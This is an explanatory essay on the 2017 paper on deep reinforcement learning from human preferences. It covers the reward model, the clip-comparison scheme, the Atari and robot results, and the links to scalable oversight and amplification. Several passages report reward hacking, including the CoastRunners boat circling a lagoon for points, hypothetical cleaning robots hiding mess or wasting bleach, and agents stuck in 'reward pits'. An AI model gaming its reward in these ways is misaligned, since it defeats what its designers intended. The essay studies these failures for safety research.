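# The 2017 experiment in learning from human preferences as a test of cheap human oversight

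## Training an agent without a written reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), describes a way to teach a program a task without writing code that defines good performance. The program played Atari games or moved a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. The program had no other guide to what it should do.

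Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, as part of the two laboratories' collaboration on AI safety research. It came out in June 2017. DeepMind's blog post about it, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), appeared on 12 June and presented the paper as the collaboration's first result. OpenAI's post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), followed a day later. Christiano and colleagues published a revised version at that year's NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in Long Beach, California. Its title page lists Brown at Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. According to TIME, Christiano, the lead author, joined OpenAI in 2017.

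### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, observes its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, along with a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts this rule so that the agent collects more reward over time. It usually aims to maximise a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes future rewards, the agent can learn to give up reward now for more later.

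Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that produces an RL agent's numerical rewards. In the best-known successes of RL before 2017, this took researchers almost no effort. Atari games already keep score, and a game of Go has a winner. For a simulated robot learning to run, the simulator already tracks position and speed, so a short formula over those quantities is enough.

Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which a reward function is hard to write. The function for the table would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings. If an engineer gives the robot a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera image, it can earn points by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or covering them with a napkin. If the engineer adds penalties for both, the robot can still throw out a half-finished cup of coffee, because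 the formula has no term for coffee. The engineer could keep adding terms for a long time. A person can tell at a glance whether the table is clean, but the engineer has to express that judgment in terms of pixel values and joint angles.

OpenAI's researchers wrote a reward function by hand for a simpler task, a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper, which OpenAI describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". This took them two hours. The function, a few lines of code, multiplies the robot's rate of backward roll by the sum of one, 0.3 times its height, 0.1 times a term for the effort at its joints, and 0.05 times a term for its backward slide. The researchers probably arrived at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 by trial and error. The function produced a backflip, but they thought it a lot less elegant than the one they got from human choices.

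Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it has but fails at what the designers wanted, is a worse failure than an ugly backflip. Jack Clark and Amodei described a case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the goal of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track good racing, and trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to knock them over as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

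In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that bad rewards have general causes that will recur however careful the designer is. They therefore reject the reply that the designer, in this case somebody at OpenAI, should just have picked a better reward. One cause is that an agent often perceives only part of what matters, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that the designer may choose a measure that normally goes along with success but stops doing so once the agent optimizes for it. For example, an office robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies, because more cleaning normally uses more bleach, may pour the bleach down the drain. They also warn that a reward function learned by a neural network could be hacked if it assigns absurdly high values to some possible situations, so replacing a written reward with a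 learned one may reduce the problem but does not eliminate it.

### When the right judgment costs too much

When a reward function is hard to write, a person can try showing the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, while imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour directly. Both need someone who can perform the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body, and the same is true of tasks for any machine with many joints and a shape unlike a person's. People can still recognise the right behaviour in such cases when they see it.

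A person could replace the reward function by watching the agent and assigning rewards. This is ordinary RL in principle, but it is impractical because modern RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues judged that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before the idea could work. They therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the human's choices, and used its predictions to reward the agent.

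*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had named this difficulty "scalable oversight" a year earlier, in June 2016. Amodei (then at Google Brain) and Christiano (then at Berkeley) were among its authors. Scalable oversight is one of five research problems the paper describes about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine-learning systems. In this problem, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way of checking it, such as asking a person. But the check takes too much time or money to run often, and the agent may behave badly because it extrapolates wrongly from the few checks it gets.

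Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers' real objective might be something like the user's verdict after a few hours of inspecting the result in detail, but no one can spend that long on every training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these do not always match the real objective. The robot should also throw away a stray candy wrapper but not a stray cellphone. It could tell the difference by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object it picks up, so it has to find a way to do the right thing with only occasional answers.

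They also turn the problem into one that researchers can run on a computer, which they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but the researchers grade it on the reward from all of them. In the version they find most interesting, the agent can request the reward on the occasions where knowing it would help most. A crude baseline, which works but very slowly, is to discard every episode without a visible reward and learn from the rest. A good method would also use the unlabelled episodes, and would ideally learn almost as fast as if every episode had come with its reward. One candidate on their list is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions to fill the gaps.

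The same pages outline a series of increasingly complex experiments. The first is a toy control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random tenth of episodes. Next come Atari games, with a few carefully requested samples of reward, and then tasks with a more complex reward structure, perhaps robot locomotion, where a human could supply the rewards in person if the learning were efficient enough. The 2017 experiment follows this 2016 programme closely. It uses Atari games, simulated robots, a reward model, and human judges, whom the system consults mostly about clips where its predictions are uncertain. The main change is that people compare two clips instead of reporting a reward.

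In the 2016 statement, a user who spends a few hours inspecting the office will know whether the robot did well, and the only obstacle is the time this takes. Later writers have extended the term to cases where the judgment itself is difficult. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, derives scalable oversight from two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour, such as summarising whole books or writing intricate code, is too complex for people to evaluate at all. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, keep only the second difficulty and define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". For Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the term means weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Comprehension Audits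 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still gives both the 2016 and 2022 definitions. Whether the 2017 experiment tested scalable oversight depends largely on the definition. It plainly addressed the time that human judgment takes, but its judges watched a video-game car or a robot leg for a second or two and hardly needed help to see what was going on.

### Delegating to copies of an assistant

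Amplification is a proposal for the harder case, where no unaided person can judge the work. For example, someone might have to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design. She cannot take in the whole document, but she can run several copies of an assistant program of modest ability. She asks one copy what the design assumes about its suppliers, another what happens if a delivery is late, and a third which parts of the plan depend on that delivery, then combines their answers. If she has split the question well, her answer is better than any single copy could have managed. The assistant then trains on her answers until it can produce similar ones in a single step, without the splitting. She gives harder pieces to copies of the improved assistant, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described this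 method under the name iterated amplification, sixteen months after the paper on human preferences. At the start the copies are useless and the person does all the work; towards the end she mostly coordinates. Christiano told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the hope is for the overseer always to stay smarter than the AI in training, because the overseer is a person plus several copies of that same AI. The method assumes that people can break hard questions into easier pieces, and it does not help with questions that cannot be split this way.

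In the 2018 experiments, the assistant learned to predict the answers of the person and her copies directly. But the three authors suspected that many important applications would instead use the 2017 method with a stronger judge, learning a reward function from this amplified overseer and then training the assistant to maximise it.

### Three readings of the experiment

One can see the 2017 experiment as a step towards amplification, because it built the part that learns from an overseer's judgments and left strengthening the overseer for later. One can also see it as older preference learning on a larger scale, since other researchers had already trained agents on human comparisons in much simpler settings. A third view is that it did not address the hard part of oversight, because it asked people only for judgments they could make unaided and in seconds.

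These readings differ on three questions: how much human effort the feedback took, and whether that stayed low as the tasks grew harder; whether the work led to amplification; and how the method's later commercial use, especially in chatbots, affected the pace of AI development.

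## How the 2017 system learned from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks together, the policy and the reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and returns the agent's reward for that moment. In the Atari games, it uses the last four screen images and leaves out the action. Both networks start from random settings, so at first the agent acts more or less at random and the predicted rewards are meaningless.

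### Three processes at once

Three processes run at the same time during training. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, the system cuts pairs of clips from recordings of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person to compare. The third adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit people's answers, and the agent then trains on the new predictions.

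None of these processes waits for the others. While a contractor compares two clips, the agent keeps practising in a simulation that, as OpenAI notes, runs much faster than real time. In the version that the programmer mrahtz rebuilt from the paper and published on GitHub, the agent's process discards new clips whenever an earlier one is still waiting to be collected, because clips are easy to produce. Answers are scarce, so the process that presents the questions pauses rather than lose one.

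The person sees two clips side by side and has four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The system stores each answer as two weights that add up to one. "Left" gives (1, 0), "right" gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (½, ½), which trains the reward model to give both clips the same total. If the person presses "can't tell", the system drops the pair. The designers asked the Atari contractors to keep "can't tell" for real confusion, presumably because each one wastes a question.

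An Atari clip covers 25 of the agent's decisions, or about 1.7 seconds. Robot clips last 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 decisions depending on the robot. In the robot tasks, the reward model trains on all the answers so far. In the Atari games, it trains repeatedly on the latest 3,000, because new answers about the agent's current play would otherwise have too little influence as old ones accumulated.

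### From answers to rewards

The person only picks the better clip, but RL needs a number for every moment. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The system adds up the predicted reward over each clip, which gives two totals, R₁ and R₂, and turns them into a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ increases relative to the other total. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Here the clips take the place of the players, and a contractor decides which one wins.

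Suppose R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731.

People also press the wrong key sometimes, even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 percent of answers are random. In the direct sequel to the 2017 work, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) write the corrected prediction as 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the formula's prediction. The formula applies to nine answers in ten, and in the remaining tenth each clip has an even chance of being chosen. In the example, the correction lowers the prediction from 0.731 to 0.708.

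The system then needs a measure of how far a prediction was from the answer. It uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(μ₁ × ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × ln P(clip 2 preferred))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two stored weights, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.708, or 0.35. If the person picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.292, or 1.23. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, or 0.79. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two totals are equal.

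Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of these losses. When a person prefers clip 1, training raises the predicted reward for what happens in clip 1 and lowers it for what happens in clip 2. A single answer doesn't show which moment in the clip led the person to prefer it. But if people repeatedly prefer clips in which an enemy ship blows up to clips in which nothing happens, the predicted reward for the explosion rises, because the preferred clips have it in common.

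The 10 percent term matters most when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose R₁ is ahead by 10 and a contractor hits the wrong arrow key. Under the plain formula, the loss is 10 and would keep growing with the gap. With the correction, every answer has a predicted probability of at least 0.05, so the loss can never exceed −ln 0.05, about 3.0. The correction also reduces the mistake's effect on R₁ − R₂ during training from nearly the largest a single answer can have to less than a thousandth of that. However, a correct answer has equally little effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

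Random answers are right half the time, so assuming that contractors answer at random 10 percent of the time amounts to assuming a 5 percent error rate on easy pairs. Ibarz and colleagues later observed error rates between 5 and 10 percent among their own annotators, so the 2017 figure is at the optimistic end. The adjustment for random answers may not have been essential. mrahtz could not see how to implement it in a way that affected training and left it out, but still trained agents to play Pong and to keep level with other cars in Enduro.

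The formula makes a larger assumption, that people choose between clips by adding up the reward in each one. It also ignores when in the clip things happen. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), later work on learning from comparisons generally kept the assumption about totals. That assumption can fail in ordinary cases. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) use a driving game in which the car loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip might show the car making three moves away from the goal and picking up a coin, while another shows it making three moves straight towards the goal without reaching it. The totals are −2 and −3, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the detour, with the same probability of 0.731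 as before. But many people would choose the car heading for the goal.

The main rival assumption is that people judge by regret, which is how far each move falls short of the best one available. On this assumption, people would prefer the car on the direct route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, in earlier work by some of the same researchers, regret fitted a set of real human choices better than total reward did. They add that total reward remains attractive because it makes a reward function simpler to learn. To calculate regret, the system has to know the best possible play under a reward function it is still learning.

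A few hundred or a few thousand answers is also very little data for a neural network, which could memorise them. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept the networks small. The robots' reward model had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari version had four image-processing layers and one more layer of 64 units. They also held back 1/e of the answers, about 37 percent, to check for memorisation. The system strengthened a penalty on large network weights when the loss on these answers rose above 1.5 times the loss on the training answers, and relaxed it when the ratio fell below 1.1.

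### Choosing which pairs to show

Most possible questions would waste a contractor's time because the answer is already predictable. To find better ones, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the stored answers, which can repeat some answers and omit others. The models' predictions therefore tend to differ more where evidence is scarce. To calculate the agent's reward, the system puts the three sets of predictions on a common scale and averages them.

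To pick questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each of the three models predicts which clip the person would prefer, and the system shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give clip 1 a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being preferred, the person's choice will show that at least one model was badly wrong. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction possible. Skipping it makes sense if the clips are equally good, since the models would learn little from a tie, but less sense if one clip is better and none of the models has learned to tell which.

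The 2017 system chooses which clips to compare by measuring disagreement among three models, an ingenious method that the learning does not depend on. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance in some tasks. Ideally, they write, the system would estimate how useful each answer would be before asking for it. In a follow-up study, Ibarz and colleagues found the method no better than choosing clips at random and dropped it because it slowed training. In mrahtz's early experiments, random choice seemed more likely to succeed. One explanation mrahtz considers is that the pairs with the most disagreement are often strange, so the person spends too little time on ordinary play.

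### Training on a reward that keeps changing

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays the same throughout training. In the 2017 system, it changed whenever people's answers changed the reward model, so an action that earned a high reward could earn a low one an hour later. This affected several design choices.

Adding the same amount to every predicted reward does not change any comparison between clips, because the clips are equally long. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and it could drift during training. The size of the rewards does not affect how behaviours rank either, but the RL algorithm takes larger steps when rewards are larger. The system therefore shifts the predictions to an average of zero and rescales them to a constant standard deviation. This is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games, where it let Christiano and colleagues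 keep the learning settings that already worked with real scores.

The timing of the questions is a compromise. The reward model has to be reasonably good from the start, because otherwise the agent may learn bad behavior that it never loses. But the model also needs new answers later, when the improved agent reaches situations that no one has judged. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons while the agent was still moving at random. That is 175 comparisons in a run with 700, the same number OpenAI used in the sample command for RL-Teacher, its public implementation of the method. For each Atari game, the researchers collected 500 comparisons and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn.

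After that, the rate of questions declined. In the Atari games it was roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of frames of training so far. It fell to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. For the robots the constant was 2 million, so the rate declined faster. The schedule was only approximate with real contractors, because they worked at uneven speeds.

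The changing reward also influenced the choice of RL algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which let the current policy act for a while, then make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. These methods then discard that experience and gather more, so each update uses rewards from a recent version of the reward model. The main alternative was a value-based method such as DQN, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and reuses a large store of old experience. If the rewards in that store come from an outdated reward model, the agent keeps learning from judgments that people have since corrected.

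For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues chose advantage actor-critic (A2C), which runs 16 copies of the game in parallel and updates the policy after every five steps. For the robots, they chose trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. TRPO relies on these small updates to keep the agent trying different things, but when the reward is changing, an agent that has already settled on one way of moving may not discover that another would now earn more reward. They therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions somewhat random. It was the only setting of the RL algorithms that they tuned for the experiment.

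Policy gradients were convenient for the method but not necessary. Ibarz and colleagues made it work with a value-based agent by storing the agent's experience without rewards. Whenever the agent reuses old experience, the current reward model recalculates the rewards.

### Taking out the hints

For an agent to learn only from human answers, its environment must not reveal the goal. Standard RL test environments reveal it in ways that are easy to miss, most importantly through when an episode ends. In the usual version of the Hopper task, the episode stops when the robot falls over. Suppose an untrained reward model returns 0.5 at every step. A robot that falls after 10 steps collects a total reward of 5, and one that stays up for 100 steps collects 50. The agent would learn to balance even though nobody had told it that falling was bad.

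*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for methods that learn rewards, isolates this effect in two tiny tasks. In each, the agent can either move back and forth between two states or enter a third that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that has learned only to give every state a negative reward will end the episode at once. That is the right choice only in the −1 task, so an algorithm tested on that task alone would seem to work very well.

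Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the episode endings. When a simulated robot falls over, the simulation continues, and a penalty in the task's true reward replaces the ending. The agent never sees this penalty directly and must learn about it from comparisons. The Atari games still restart after the last life, but the agent gets no signal that a life or game has ended, so its training is one continuous episode. The program that gives synthetic feedback counts the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

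The Atari screen also shows the score, so a reward model could have learned to rely on the digits and ignore the play. The researchers painted the score area black in all seven games, and also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. For the robots, they removed a term from the standard reward functions used to measure performance. That term penalises strong forces at the joints, which a person watching a clip cannot see.

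These changes made the test fairer and the tasks somewhat harder. A pendulum that has fallen stays down, so contractors were told to expect "a lot of ties". In the submarine game Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues' agent never learned to come up for air. They blamed the missing endings, because the penalty for losing the game was small and an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies.

### What the contractors already knew

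The contractors were the remaining source of information about the goal, and the designers had told them what the goal was. The paper includes their full instructions. For the Atari games, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played. They then received a short guide to good and bad play. In Space Invaders, it is good to shoot enemy ships and very bad to get shot. In Enduro, the aim is to pass as many cars as possible and avoid being passed.

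The guides for the robot tasks are more exact. For Hopper, contractors had to compare how far the joint nearest the robot's pointed end moved to the right, and use that joint's height only to break a tie. For a robot arm that reaches for a red dot, they had to judge a clip worse if the arm was close for half of it and far away for the other half than if it stayed at a middling distance. A penalty on the square of the distance would rank the clips the same way. Distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 1 + 1 = 2. The contractors thus had a fairly complete reward function in words, including how to add it up over time.

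The designers also asked the contractors to judge only what they could see happen in the clip, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. This was partly because the two clips usually begin in different places, and a contractor might otherwise reward the agent for a lucky start. The rule also brings people closer to the formula, which assumes that they add up what happens inside the clip and ignore where it leads. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since shown that people trained to follow a particular rule for comparing clips make choices that come close to it, and that in some settings rewording the question is enough to shift their choices. So the instructions may partly explain why the formula fit the contractors' choices well in 2017.

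*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or decide on their own authority as representatives of the public. Coyne's examples come from language models, but the Atari contractors were extending the designers' judgments. If a contractor had preferred the clip in which the ship gets shot, the researchers would have counted it as an error.

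The contractors translated a goal such as "pass as many cars as you can" into several thousand judgments about what was on the screen. They were not asked to work out what a good outcome would be, so the experiment measured how much human effort it takes to convey a goal that somebody has already settled. Later researchers kept this arrangement and gave raters more preparation. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, had annotators play each Atari game for at least ten minutes and had an expert work through five sample judgments for every task.

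Such guides can themselves introduce errors. In the follow-up study by Ibarz and colleagues, the annotators for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to lose the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. The 2017 guide to Breakout begins with hitting the ball with the paddle. If the later annotators used a similar guide, the error may have started with its writers.

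Christiano and colleagues judged the clips themselves for the backflip and the other new behaviours. Because they had also chosen the goals, they didn't have to explain them to anyone else.

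## What the agents learned, and what failed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid the reward from the agent and used it only to grade performance. They also trained three new behaviours that had no reward function, and then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

In each graded task, one agent learned from human comparisons. Others learned from synthetic feedback, in which a program picked whichever of two clips had more true reward. The rest trained directly on the true reward by ordinary RL. The synthetic runs help locate the cause of a failure. If an agent learns badly even from a program that never makes a mistake, the cause must be the reward model, the RL algorithm or the small number of comparisons, rather than human error.

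### Eight simulated robots

Five of the robots (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant) had to travel to the right. Reacher, a robot arm, had to keep its tip near a red dot. The other two tasks were to balance a pendulum and a double pendulum. The single pendulum was included because that task is about as hard as those in earlier research.

Each human-trained agent received 700 comparisons, while agents trained on synthetic answers from a program received 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700, the method came close to ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and the results varied more. Human answers were usually somewhat less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, 700 human answers were as effective as between 350 and 700 synthetic ones.

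The evidence for that last estimate is thin. The synthetic and RL curves average five runs each, but every human curve is a single run, and luck plays a large part in RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots here, on the Half-Cheetah robot with only the random seed changed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, mrahtz reports that settings that had worked on the simplest test task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeats. A single run therefore can't show whether human answers are half as good as synthetic ones or just as good. The finding that agents can learn these tasks at all from 700 human comparisons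 is much safer, since it held across the set of tasks.

One of the paper's authors gave the feedback for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, so contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave feedback on only the other six of the eight tasks. In one of those six, Hopper, the agent progressed irregularly because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the program's answers come from the true reward and contain less information. In the reviews NIPS (2017) published, one reviewer called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The paper's explanation is reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps that tend to lead to success. A reward model learns only from whole clips, so it gives some reward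 to whatever usually comes before the rewarded event, and the agent receives rewards earlier.

mrahtz saw signs of this in Pong, where a reward model trained on synthetic feedback seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball. The game itself gives points only when the ball gets past a paddle. But shaping is easier to believe in Pong than in the robot tasks, whose true rewards depend on position and speed and so already guide the agent at every step. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues add that the difference may come from the scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus, the small extra reward for varied actions. They describe adding this bonus when the agent learns from a reward model, so the two sets of runs may have differed in more than the reward.

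On Ant, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback. The contractors' guide told them to look first for the robot standing upright, and to consider its speed to the right only when both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The contractors therefore applied a different standard from the program that generated the synthetic feedback, and much of the improvement was due to the guide's instructions.

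### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons, or on 3,300 or more synthetic ones. The paper's text repeats the robots' figures of 350, 700 and 1,400 for Atari, apparently by mistake. Ibarz and colleagues later tabulated rounded scores for six of the games, along with the average scores of an expert game tester whose demonstrations they reused from earlier research.

| Game | 3,300 synthetic comparisons | 5,500 synthetic comparisons | Expert game tester |
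|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | −8 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 |

Christiano and colleagues compare their agents with RL on the real score, which is sometimes a weak baseline. In BeamRider and Pong, synthetic feedback matched RL or came close with only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert, it approached the level of RL more slowly. The Seaquest agent's 1,200 points are less than a fiftieth of the tester's average, so the agent trained by RL on the real score also played badly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved but never caught up with RL, though the Space Invaders agent often cleared the first level.

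Agents trained on human feedback generally did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer. The paper gives several possible reasons. Contractors make mistakes, and two working on the same run may apply different standards. They also work at uneven speeds, so a burst of answers can all concern one narrow stage of the agent's play. As with the robots, each curve for human feedback shows a single run.

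Qbert was the clearest failure of human feedback. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and the agent trained on people's judgments never got past the first level. The synthetic runs did much better, so the method could learn the game from correct answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge, which would mean that the contractors had trouble judging even a simple video game.

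DeepMind's post, by Leike and colleagues, lists Breakout and Qbert among the games where the system "failed to work at all", but the paper reports a Breakout score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. The later table gives 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons, so reaching 50 presumably took more than 5,500. The paper's scores come from synthetic feedback, so Leike and colleagues may have been describing the run with human judges. Or they may have been applying a stricter standard, since 20 is about half the tester's score.

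In Enduro, human feedback worked far better than synthetic feedback. An agent that steers at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the real score or from synthetic feedback based on that score. The contractors tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from long before it could overtake. The human-trained agent beat the RL baseline, and in its post, DeepMind called the agent's results superhuman. One of the NIPS reviewers had suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, and not strictly by the reward in it.

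But Enduro was hard mainly for the RL algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had chosen. They say that DQN, the value-based alternative, reaches comparable results when trained on the real score. When Ibarz and colleagues combined DQN with 6,800 synthetic comparisons, their agent scored about 1,600 with no human judgment involved, well above the tester's 641. The contractors' feedback had made up for a weakness in the original agent's exploration that DQN did not have.

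Human shaping can also do harm. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, where the agents also had the tester's demonstrations, human feedback beat synthetic feedback only in BeamRider and was clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. People helped in Ant and Enduro, where their hints happened to be good, but those two results don't show that people are good at guiding an agent step by step.

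### Behaviours without a score

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tried three. Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. According to OpenAI, this took about 70 hours of simulated experience. Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. Each took less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames taught an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly even for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. mrahtz got the same behaviour in a time-limited version of the game that ended before the weather could change.

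These results are harder to assess than the others because there is no true reward with which to score them. The evidence consists of videos and the researchers' own judgment of them. The videos clearly show a backflip, but they don't establish how reliably the method produces one.

It is also unclear how much the reward model had to generalise. mrahtz noticed that by the end of training in Enduro, the person has judged clips covering nearly every position the car can take on the track. The reward model could succeed largely by memorising those examples. In a task with too many situations for a person to cover, it would have to extend a few judgments to cases unlike any in the training data. Keeping level with traffic in Enduro may not have tested whether it could do that.

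The published accounts disagree about who taught the agents. Leike and colleagues write that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, and give backflips as an example. According to the paper, its authors gave the feedback for all three behaviours, including the backflip, though the contractors' guide has a rule for keeping level in Enduro, so contractors may have tried that one too. Anyone can recognise a finished backflip, but early in training no clip shows one, and the judge has to decide whether a twitch or a backward fall is the better start. Someone who knows how the reward model uses the answers may well choose better. The contractors' work on the robots and games shows that non-experts can teach an agent a goal that comes with written instructions, but the paper has no comparable evidence that they can teach it a backflip.

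### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues then ran six ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. All six used synthetic feedback, with 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

One ablation chose pairs at random instead of selecting those on which the three reward models disagreed. Another used a single reward model and so also chose pairs at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. A third removed the penalty on large network weights and left only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. The method can evidently work without any of these features, since mrahtz's reproduction had none of them.

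Clip length mattered more. When the researchers cut the robot clips to a single frame, performance fell sharply, and they estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up for it. Longer clips give the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. People spend most of their time on a very short clip working out what is going on, so judging time grows with clip length only beyond a certain point. The researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to the clip, and settled on one to two seconds.

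Another ablation replaced comparisons with scores. The program reported each clip's true total reward, and the reward model was trained to predict it with the smallest squared error. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose three clips have totals of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the best clip gives a squared error of 100, while swapping the predictions for the other two gives a combined error of only 2. Training therefore mostly reduces the error on the large total and may never put the small ones in the right order. When the model learns from comparisons, the pair worth 1 and 2 counts as much as any other pair. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

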